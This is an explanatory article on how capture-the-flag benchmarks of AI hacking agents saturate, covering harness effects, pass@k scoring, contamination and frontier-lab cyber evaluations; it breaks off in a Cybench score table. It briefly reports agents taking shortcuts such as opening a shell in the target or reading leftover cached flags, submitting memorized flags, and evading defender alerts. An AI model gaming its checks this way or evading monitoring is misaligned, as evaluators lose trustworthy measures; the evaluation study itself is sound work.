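# Saturation and ceiling effects in capture-the-flag benchmarks of AI hacking ability

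## What hacking benchmarks score, and what a ceiling does to the score

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which a participant proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable computer system. Human hackers use it for training and competition, and since 2023 researchers have also used it to measure what language models can do. A CTF benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks, and the score is the share of tasks in which an agent submits the right flag. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs commands, reads their output and chooses the next step. *Language Agents as Hackers* introduced an early CTF benchmark, InterCode-CTF, in 2023. Its 100 tasks cover skills such as forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The agents of that year had some basic security knowledge but could not complete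 tasks with several steps.

Such suites have become outdated quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A July 2026 Axios article, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, applied this remark to hacking. In it, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, claimed that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in that claim. The Stanford remark concerns AI tests in general, and elsewhere the same chapter gives harder tests "a few years" of usefulness. The faster pace fits hacking better. On Cybench,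 a suite of 40 professional-level tasks, the best unaided score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%, the steepest improvement among the agent benchmarks that Stanford HAI tracks.

A score that close to the top leaves it unclear how much better the next model is. It also leaves it unclear whether the weaknesses hacking agents were known for have lessened, because what the score can show about them depends on what it counted.

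### From one flag to a benchmark score

Suppose a small web server publishes recipes. Each page's address ends in a file name, such as soup.txt, and the server opens whatever file the visitor names. The task's author has put a flag, the string FLAG{copper-kettle}, in a file outside the recipe folder. An agent receives a one-line description and the server's address. It opens soup.txt, notices that the address contains the file name, and requests flag.txt from one folder up. The server returns an error because no such file exists there. The agent then requests the site's configuration file, finds the name of a private folder in it, fetches the flag from that folder and submits it. An automatic grader compares the string with the right answer and records a 1. It would have recorded a 0 if the agent had stopped at the error.

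Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* divides such a test into a sealed-off target, the information the agent starts with, its tools and the grader. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, limits its number of turns and gives it a way to submit answers. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into the harness, the tools and the number of attempts to bring out what a model can do. A score always reflects a model in a particular harness, and a weak harness can lower a strong model's score.

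The number of attempts matters as much. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. An agent that finds the recipe flag in one attempt out of five has a pass@1 of 20% on that task, but an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A suite therefore reaches its ceiling much earlier under pass@10 than under pass@1. Pass@k is more relevant for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, since one success is enough, and pass@1 is more relevant for an attacker who has only one chance.

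Evaluators also set a token budget, a cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used caps of 2.5 million tokens for easier CTF tasks, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for simulated network attacks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the testing company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a larger budget can be used for one long attempt or several shorter ones. If success is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

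The recipe task takes a handful of requests to one machine. Someone attacking a company network has to find a way in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and gain higher privileges, and an early error can make all the later steps fail. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, even expert-level CTF tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. Evaluators imitate such attacks in a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines.

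### The limitations that people hope to track

Researchers who read the records of failed runs keep finding the same few limitations. One is that agents lose the plan over many steps. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, classified 200 failed runs from five agent systems. In 18% of them, the agent had forgotten something it had found earlier, typically a password it needed to log in. In another 12%, it completed the separate stages of an attack but failed to connect them. The failure analysis in *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) includes agents that confused their own machine with the target and searched the wrong one for the flag.

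Agents also handle failed approaches badly. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) use the word "fixation" for an agent that keeps varying a failed tactic, such as by trying another username or word list, without changing its broader approach. Of the runs that Deng and colleagues classified, 16% failed because the agent committed too early to a single path and missed easier ones. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) reports that some agents frequently reissued commands they had already completed. The opposite fault is to drop a sound idea after one error, as the recipe agent would have done if it had stopped at the missing file.

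The inability to recover from a failed step is closely related, since an agent must first correctly identify whether the step failed. In some runs in *Staying on the Attack Path*, the agent had gained command-line access to the target but treated the attempt as a failure and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run.

The last limitation concerns noise, the traces and alerts that could reveal an agent to a defender. Most benchmarks have no defender. AISI's cyber ranges did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts, and AISI concluded that it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added defending agents to simulated networks. In one scenario, an attacker that had taken over all 16 machines without defenders took over none with them. The defenders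 also closed security holes, so the drop does not measure how visible the attacker was. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges.

The score reflects very little of how an agent works. An agent that finds the recipe flag in four requests gets a 1, and so does one that guesses eight thousand file names and fills the server's log with errors. An agent that forgets the name of the private folder and has to look it up again also gets a 1, provided it stays within its budget. An agent gets a 0 whether it never understood the address, gave up, or retrieved the flag but overlooked it in a long printout. A rising success rate can mean that one of these failures has become rarer, but it can equally result from more attempts, a larger budget, better tools, or contamination (the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in the model's training data).

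Short tasks are also weak evidence of planning ability, because they seldom require a long plan. On a suite of web tasks of one to three steps, Deng and colleagues traced 68% of failures to missing tools or knowledge. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, they traced 79% to failures to plan or keep track. A model can therefore reach the top of a short-task benchmark by learning the tools better, without improving its planning. The runs used models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages will have changed since. The tendency for planning failures to increase with task length is more likely to hold, because short tasks require little planning.

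Lovelace and colleagues show how easy it is to credit a better score to the wrong cause. Their older system, in which a person typed in commands proposed by the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, finished one of three target machines. A newer autonomous system with Claude Opus 4.8 finished all three. The model, harness and degree of autonomy had all changed, so the researchers decline to say which made the difference. The usual explanation for failures like the older system's was lost memory, so they gave both systems a store of earlier findings, but neither did better. In the stalled runs they reviewed, the agents had the evidence for a next step but never turned it into a plan. The scores alone could not have shown whether the problem was memory or planning.

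### Floors, ceilings and broken tasks

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish between models. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that every model scores near zero, which also hides their differences. In preliminary tests for *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) found that no agent obtained the final flag on any of ten target machines, so every model would have scored zero on flags alone. The researchers divided each machine into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first command line, and the best of ten models then completed 35% of them on average. A price limit excluded the most expensive models from the comparison. Partial credit does little to reduce a ceiling effect, because an agent that captures every flag will usually have passed every checkpoint as well.

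*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) uses simulations to measure the loss at the ceiling. When the test was suitably difficult, the best fifth of the simulated examinees received 369 distinct ability estimates. When the examinees had become so able that a quarter of them answered everything correctly, about 43 distinct estimates remained. No statistical method can separate examinees with perfect scores, because their answers are identical.

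Evaluators need information besides scores to tell apart models that have saturated a benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, uses only the records of correctly solved tasks, including tasks from Cybench and InterCode-CTF. A language model compared these records in pairs, and the researchers used its judgments to predict each model's ability on harder tasks. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than when they used saturated scores alone. The method is still fragile, as judge models from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

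A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer ranks them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks were saturated. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are just as hard to tell apart but remain well below the ceiling, so a better model could still make the test useful again.

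The attainable maximum is the highest score a perfect solver could get, and it can be below 100%. If 3 of 40 tasks have a server that never starts or a wrong flag in the answer file, the maximum is 92.5%, and a model at 92% has almost no room to improve. Faulty questions also occur outside hacking benchmarks. Stanford HAI cites invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% on nine general benchmarks. However, the label on its chart, "Precision@50", suggests that these rates cover only the fifty most suspicious questions, in which case the rates for whole benchmarks would be lower.

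### How steady progress comes to look like a stall

The distortion near a floor or a ceiling follows from a formula that educational testers have used for decades:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here *success* is the probability that a model solves a task, and ability and difficulty are numbers on one common scale. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. This is the Rasch model, which *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes as the simplest member of item response theory, a family of methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. (Time horizons, the lengths of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, come from a similar curve with human working time in the place of difficulty.)

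In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 40 equally difficult tasks, and model ability rises by exactly one unit per generation.

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain on the previous generation | Standard error of the log-odds with 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | – | 0.74 |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points | 0.49 |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points | 0.36 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 0.32 |
| +1 | 73% | 23 points | 0.36 |
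| +2 | 88% | 15 points | 0.49 |
| +3 | 95% | 7 points | 0.74 |
| +4 | 98% | 3 points | 1.19 |

Progress is constant throughout, but somebody who saw only the scores would report a slow start, an acceleration in the middle and a stall at the end, and might look for causes of all three. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) states the same point as a rule: a benchmark's power to distinguish systems depends mostly on the tasks whose difficulty is close to the frontier. Under the formula, the information that one task yields about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.018 at 98.2%, so an evaluator needs about fourteen tasks at 98.2% to learn as much as from one task at 50%.

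Converting each score into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, straightens the bent curve. The conversion reverses the formula and gives ability minus difficulty, so the eight scores become −3, −2, −1 and so on up to +4. Log-odds also make changes at low and high scores comparable. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That would raise the same model's log-odds from −2.9 to −0.8, a gain equal to about two generations on the invented scale.

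The conversion to log-odds becomes unstable near 100%. With 40 tasks, going from 20 to 21 solved adds 0.10 to the log-odds. Going from 38 to 39 adds 0.72, and going from 39 to 40 adds an infinite amount, because the number of failures is then zero. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure, but then 40 out of 40 becomes 4.4 and 100 out of 100 becomes 5.3, a difference that reflects only the length of the test. The last column of the table shows the uncertainty from having only 40 tasks. At +4 it exceeds one unit, which is the whole step between two generations. The raw score looks more precise near the ceiling, with a standard error of 2 points at 98% compared with 8 points at 50%.

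Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so converting scores to log-odds straightens the line only roughly. If half of the tasks have difficulty −3 and half +3, models of ability −1, 0 and +1 will score 45%, 50% and 55%. The score rises slowly because these models already solve most of the easy tasks but few of the hard ones. A plateau well below 100% can therefore come from a gap in the difficulty of the tasks. To follow progress past such gaps and ceilings, evaluators use linking, which places different benchmarks on one scale by using models tested on more than one of them.

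### What forty out of forty allows

A perfect score on 40 tasks is still compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. If a model fails a fraction f of such tasks, its chance of solving 40 in a row is (1 − f)⁴⁰, which is 5% when f = 7.2%. To bring the bound down to 1%, a model would have to solve 299 tasks without a failure. These bounds assume that the tasks are independent and a fair sample of their kind, and they do not hold if the solutions were in the training data.

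Comparisons between the leading models have the same problem. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error and convert the ratio R into an index, exp(−R²), that approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. Suppose the first model has solved 40 of 40 tasks and the fifth 38. Their default setting discounts large tests by using the square root of the number of tasks, which gives R = 0.58 and an index of 0.72, classed as high saturation. Counting all 40 tasks gives R = 1.45 and an index of 0.12, classed as low. The label therefore depends on the convention for counting tasks, but neither ratio reaches the 1.96 that a standard significance test requires, so the two-task lead does not establish that the first model is better.

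A few percentage points of failure hidden by a perfect score matter most in long attacks. In an attack of thirty steps, each as hard as one benchmark task, where a single failure ends the attempt, a model that never fails a step would always finish. A model that fails 7.2% of the time could also score 40 out of 40 on the benchmark, but it would finish the attack only about 11% of the time. If it noticed each failed step and got one independent second try, it would finish about 85% of the time. Its success in a long attack therefore depends largely on how well it recovers from failures, which forty separate tasks hardly measure.

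## InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench: scores moved by the test set-up

InterCode-CTF's hundred tasks come from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. *InterCode* (2023) explains that the agent works in a sealed-off container because some of the commands it needs could permanently damage a real system. Few of the tasks involve breaking into anything. Four ask the agent to exploit a faulty program, and two ask it to attack a website. The rest cover general skills (33 tasks), reverse engineering (27), cryptography (19) and forensics (15).

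The best published score on these tasks rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% in December 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, reports the 95% result and compares it with three earlier ones.

| Published result | Tasks solved | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0, tested by Google DeepMind, March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 29% |
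| EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools, September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade Research, December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

The table's rows differ in harness and task list as well as in model, and Palisade's agent had five attempts at each task. The table is therefore not purely a record of how fast models learned to hack. Palisade's experiments show how much such differences in set-up can affect scores.

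### One model, 26 tasks or 78

InterCode-CTF's default harness allowed ten commands per task. It showed the model no more than five of its earlier commands and cut each output off after 500 characters. With one attempt per task under these limits, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 26 of the 85 tasks that Palisade considered usable. With ten attempts, it solved 43.

In these runs, agents often found a flag but had no turn left to submit it. The researchers raised the turn limit, gave the model its full history with outputs of up to 3,500 characters, and installed the software it had tried to use. They also turned on structured output, which holds the model's replies to a fixed format, so that commands run and flags arrive in the right form. Finally, they adopted ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought about what it has seen before choosing the next command.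 With these changes, 30 turns and five attempts, GPT-4o solved 78 tasks.

The model was the same in both runs, so the whole rise from 26 to 78 came from elicitation. Extra attempts in the old harness account for 17 of the 52 additional tasks. The other 35 required the new harness, which reached 78 with half as many attempts. The researchers raised the score from 78 to 81 by adding a single planning step in which o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote the plan. When GPT-4o wrote the plan itself, the agent solved 79.

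The default harness also made OpenAI's models appear to be getting worse at hacking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks in one attempt, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 26.

Turtayev and colleagues then changed their best configuration one part at a time.

| Change to the best configuration | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
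| No planning step | 78 |
| No added software packages | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini chooses the actions instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

Differences of two to four tasks may be luck, since the researchers found that an agent could solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next under identical settings. The loss of eight tasks without structured output is harder to explain by luck, and it has little to do with hacking skill. With o1-preview doing the planning, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 71 tasks in the better harness, while GPT-4o solved only 43 in the default one with twice as many attempts.

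These single changes explain only part of the improvement. The losses from separately removing the plan, the packages, the long time limit, the extra turns and the structured output add up to 21 tasks, but the best configuration solved 38 more tasks than the default harness with ten attempts. Part of the rest probably comes from combinations of changes, and part from the longer history and the ReAct prompting, which the ablations left in place. The researchers consider ReAct their most important improvement, which is plausible, but their ablation table contains no run without it.

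### Eighty-five tasks or a hundred

Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required the agent to see images, and one asked for details of a website that no longer matched the flag. The highest possible score on the full suite in their set-up was therefore 85%. Counting only the remaining 85 tasks raises the score for 40 solved tasks from 40% to 47%, and for 81 solved tasks from 81% to 95%.

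The 15 excluded tasks make Palisade's score harder to compare with EnIGMA's. EnIGMA's 72 solutions would be 85% of the remaining 85 tasks if it failed all 15 excluded ones, but only 67% (57 of 85) if it somehow solved them all. Palisade's apparent lead of 23 percentage points could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 28. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks when Palisade reran it in the default harness, the same number as in the original test on 100, so the excluded tasks had probably contributed little to its early score.

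DeepMind's denominator is uncertain in another way. Turtayev and colleagues list 22 tasks that DeepMind excluded, which would leave 78 tasks, not the 81 in the published score.

The problem is worst for single categories. On tasks about exploiting faulty programs, the reported success rate rose from 0% (zero of four) to 100% (one of one), and the researchers list this category among those they saturated. The later figure covers one task because the other three had been excluded. The perfect score on web attacks covers two tasks, both of which GPT-4 had already solved in 2023.

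### Nine flags without solving the tasks

The result was so far above earlier ones that the researchers suspected contamination. Their suspicion grew when an agent built on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from other tasks after getting stuck. In one case, an agent working on Task 16 submitted a flag it had retrieved from a web address in Task 54.

As a check, Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns per task. It submitted the right flag for nine tasks. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they read as a sign that the tasks were straightforward. However, the agent could also produce a memorized flag within a turn or two, so its speed doesn't show whether the tasks were easy or the flags were memorized. Two of the seven tasks are identical, so the nine tasks contain eight distinct puzzles.

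Those nine tasks alone can hardly explain the high score. Even if the agent had solved all nine in the main experiment, removing them would leave 72 of 76, or 95%. The check would miss a model that cannot reproduce the flag but has learned the method from a published solution. The researchers conclude that some of the benchmark was probably in the training data and that this may explain why GPT models started from a higher baseline than Gemini.

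Contamination is a weaker explanation for the rise from 26 to 78, because GPT-4o had the same training in both runs. A better harness with more attempts could still have given the model more chances to recall material it remembered, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### What the low scores had been taken to show

Early evaluators drew conclusions about the models themselves from these low scores. According to Turtayev and colleagues, DeepMind's result on InterCode-CTF suggested that models had little ability to exploit vulnerabilities. CyberSecEval 2, a broader security test that Meta released in 2024, seemed to support this. Its tasks included buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, overwriting neighboring memory.

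In June 2024, Google's security research team Project Zero reran part of CyberSecEval 2 for Project Naptime, using a better agent design and allowing multiple attempts. The score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100%, and the score on advanced memory corruption rose from 24% to 76%. Turtayev and colleagues modeled their study on this rerun.

Better elicitation thus refuted the claim that models of the time lacked the skill for short exploitation tasks and school-level puzzles. Even GPT-4 from 2023 solved 53 of the 85 tasks, up from 40, when Palisade gave it ten attempts in the default harness. Some of the apparent forgetfulness also came from the harness, which had removed earlier findings from the model's view.

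*Language Agents as Hackers* had made a different claim, that agents could not complete tasks with several steps. The high scores are much weaker evidence on that point, and the 95% score leaves open whether agents can plan. Palisade's agents often needed only one or two turns, and they solved four fewer tasks when the limit was cut from 30 turns to 10. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that explores several lines of attack in parallel, did not improve on the best result.

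The same applies to recovery from failed steps. The researchers saw agents switch approaches within a run. But each of the five attempts started in a fresh environment, whereas an attacker inside a real network cannot reset it. An agent that failed to recover in the first four attempts could still earn full credit in the fifth.

InterCode-CTF can still distinguish between much weaker models, though it no longer does so for the leading ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, uses it to test small language models that run on local hardware.

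### OpenAI's changing set of challenges

Turtayev and colleagues recommended moving to harder sets, including *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), an open-source collection of offensive-security challenges. Models solved fewer than half of its tasks at release. OpenAI has built its own CTF test. Its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, describe the challenges only as curated and publicly available, so OpenAI's percentages cannot continue a trend line that begins with NYU CTF Bench scores.

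An in-house expert at OpenAI sorted the challenges into high-school, college and professional levels. A professional challenge requires at least two linked exploitation steps and can't be solved by copying a textbook example. The model works on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each challenge and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts".

This scoring method can give a high score to a model that rarely succeeds. In the usual calculation, a challenge solved once in 16 attempts counts as 75% solved, because a random selection of 12 attempts includes the successful one three times out of four. Two successes count as 95%. The corresponding pass@1 figures are 6% and 13%. If "best set" means that OpenAI selects the 12 most favorable attempts, even one success earns full credit. A score near 100% on the professional-level challenges therefore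 means that the model can eventually find almost every flag, possibly after many failures.

OpenAI has also replaced the challenges repeatedly.

| System cards | Challenge set | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Up to o3 (April 2025) | Original set with three levels | OpenAI brought in newer challenges and removed trivial ones |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) to GPT-5.5 | Revised set, later reported for the professional level only | GPT-5.5 saturated it |
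| GPT-5.6 | 63 harder challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None | OpenAI retired the test as saturated |

Scores are comparable only within a row, and even there the trend depends on the measure. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, reports that it matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional challenges. Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles and so a weak source, reproduces a comparison from the launch in which the newer model leads by 77.6% to 67.4% on a cybersecurity CTF. A difference in the number of attempts could produce both results. If both models eventually solve the same challenges but the newer one needs fewer tries, pass@1 rises while pass@12 does not change. This explanation is a guess, because the reproduced comparison does not give its number of attempts.

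GPT-5.5 scored so close to the maximum on the revised set that OpenAI did not run the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro on it. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI then selected 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a large amount of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models, scored 96.7% on them, so the new set was already saturated in the first system card that reported it.

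Selecting challenges this way exaggerates the gap between Sol and GPT-5.3-Codex, the model used for the selection. Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures will have been bad luck, and it would probably solve a few of those challenges on a fresh run, whereas Sol's failures played no part in the selection. Such a filter also tends to keep broken tasks, because no model solves them, but Sol's score shows that the set contains few. Even allowing for the selection effect, the rise from rare success to 96.7% is large, and it is better evidence of progress than two high scores on the older set would have been. Contamination remains possible because the challenges are public.

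### CVE-Bench and the simulated networks

By November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI was already reporting two other tests alongside the CTF challenges. One was CVE-Bench, a public benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications. The other was Cyber Range, a set of OpenAI's own simulated networks first used with o3.

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, averaging over three single attempts per challenge. It gives the agent neither a description of the vulnerability nor the application's source code. Because of technical problems, it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those 34. On all 40, its score would lie between 77% and 92%, depending on how it did on the other six.

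Its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three runs out of 102, with a standard error of roughly 4.5 percentage points if the runs are independent. OpenAI describes the newer model as slightly more consistent and treats this as a possible indicator of high capability, but the scores are too close to show that it was better at all.

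The change is larger on the ranges, which contain 15 scenarios. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 93% |

Four of the 15 scenarios were new with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have had a pass rate of 82% on the other eleven, and adding the harder scenarios lowered the same model's pass rate to 60%. The apparent decline with GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to one scenario and may be chance, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 16 trials about 19% of the time.

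The rise from 8 to 12 came in the same release in which OpenAI saw no material change in peak CTF performance. The professional challenges alone would have shown no progress.

Some of the newly passed scenarios directly test the known limitations. In one, the agent has to control a machine through an unreliable connection, which takes repeated probing and waiting. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to complete it, and OpenAI took this as a sign of better long-term control and recovery. In another, earlier models had succeeded only when testers supplied the memory addresses needed for the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex found the modified program on the network, worked out how it functioned and exploited it without being given the addresses.

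These are OpenAI's interpretations of its own model's runs. They make it likely that agents had become better at sustaining a long attack, but a model passes if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so the pass rate doesn't measure how reliable the improvement was. Part of the improvement may also come from a change in how the models handle memory. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task over several context windows (the text a model can take in at once), and GPT-5.3-Codex used the same technique. Palisade's early agents, by contrast, had worked with five truncated outputs.

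### What a passed test can rule out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, classes a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes the limits of the three tests. CTF challenges follow prepared attack paths and test isolated skills. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The ranges lack the defenses and monitoring of a hardened target and contain fewer distractions than a network in real use.

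For these reasons OpenAI treats strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. A clear failure on one test could keep a model below the threshold, as happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI judged too inconsistent. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI classed it as High because the company could no longer rule out that level of capability.

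These tests could only rule out a capability, and they can no longer do that once every new model passes. Even a failure is informative only if the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its evaluations as lower bounds because better prompting, longer runs or a different harness might raise the results.

OpenAI needed other evidence for the next level, "Critical". GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 range scenarios, but both it and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below Critical because they could not produce a complete working attack on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical after the model attacked a hardened browser and operating system under expert supervision. With Astra, OpenAI also retired the CTF test and CVE-Bench. Astra immediately scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacement benchmarks, and OpenAI's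 *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the benchmark with newer vulnerabilities because of contamination concerns.

Models' ability to avoid detection has improved less clearly than their other skills. In one of OpenAI's range scenarios, an agent that sets off too many alerts is temporarily locked out. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking failed this scenario and GPT-5.5 passed, where one success in 16 trials again counted as a pass. Irregular, which evaluates OpenAI's models on separate short challenges, measured average success rates on evasion tasks of 48% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 54% for GPT-5.5, 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for Astra. Across the same four models, success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 73% to 100%. The suite has only 22 challenges, so small differences between the evasion scores mean little, but evasion did not show a gain comparable to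 the one in exploitation.

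## Cybench: from hard test to full marks

OpenAI replaced its challenges so often that their scores do not form a single series. Cybench should be easier to track over time, because its 40 tasks have been public since August 2024 and anyone can run them. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) wanted the suite "to remain relevant for years to come", and the best model they tested solved 17.5% of the tasks with one attempt at each. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task it attempted on all ten tries.

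### Forty tasks from four competitions

The tasks come from four competitions for professionals: HackTheBox (17 tasks), SekaiCTF (12), Glacier (9) and HKCert (2). Sixteen are about cryptography and only two are about exploiting faulty programs. The other 22 cover web security (8), reverse engineering (6), forensics (4) and miscellaneous skills (4).

Zhang and colleagues expected many tasks to be too hard, so they added subtasks for partial credit. In MOTP, a task from HKCert, the agent has to log in to a website that requires a password and three one-time codes. The site's source files reveal the password, and a bug lets a visitor get past the code check by sending the value "true" instead of a number. In the subtasks, the agent has to identify the file with the password, the file with the bug, the faulty operator, the type of value that gets past the check and finally the flag. GPT-4o failed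 the second subtask but completed the other four, including the flag, so it scored 80%.

An agent can attempt a task with or without these questions as guidance, and the headline scores come from unguided runs. In the main 2024 experiment, the agent had one attempt of at most 15 steps and could see only its last three steps. The grader also gave credit if the flag appeared in a command's output, even if the agent overlooked it.

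The researchers wrote a solution script for every task to prove it could be solved, and they read the agents' runs by hand to look for shortcuts. In one early run, the agent opened a command line inside the target server, which was running in the agent's own environment. In another, it recovered the flag from cached data left over from the set-up. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before publishing.

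### What first solve time measures

Cybench rates a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first team in the competition took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time is measured during the competition, whereas organizers usually assign points before anyone has attempted the challenge.

First solve time also predicted the 2024 results well. Zhang and colleagues saw at least some success on 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none on any that took longer. When they weighted each task by the logarithm of its first solve time, the best score fell from 17.5% to 8.4%, because the solved tasks were the quick ones.

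First solve time is much less useful as a measure of a typical expert's effort, because it records the fastest of hundreds of teams, and a team can share the work among several people. Suppose that all 831 teams in the Glacier competition start on a task that takes the median team two hours, and that about two thirds of them need between 44 minutes and five and a half hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first solve time will be about six minutes, even though the median team takes two hours.

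On hard tasks, first solve times can instead overstate working time. The clock starts when the organizers release a challenge, even if every team begins with something else, so a first solve time of almost 25 hours may include time spent on other challenges, meals and sleep. First solve times therefore can't be converted into working hours with a single factor.

The times also come from different kinds of records. For SekaiCTF and Glacier, the researchers used automatic announcements of first solves. HackTheBox had no such record, so they used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, although one of the other 4,485 teams may have been faster on a given task. For MOTP, they knew only that four teams had solved it by 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. They assumed that it belonged to a second batch, released after four hours, and recorded 52 minutes.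 If it had been in the first batch, the recorded time would have been nearly five hours. GPT-4o's best result with guidance, reported as a 52-minute task, was on MOTP.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives its own rough difficulty ratings, based on how long a challenge would take one person. Anything under an hour and a half is rated easy. The company warns against confusing these times with an experienced team's first solve time.

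### The scores from 2024 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues published the first scores. Princeton's *Cybench* leaderboard added independent runs of models released up to early 2025, and Anthropic's system cards report scores as they rose to the maximum. The table tracks the leading model in each series.

| Model and release date | Score | Attempts | Tasks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 17.5% | One | 40 | Zhang and colleagues |
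| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an interactive terminal or web search | 20% | Best of three | 40 | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 25% | One | 40 | Princeton |
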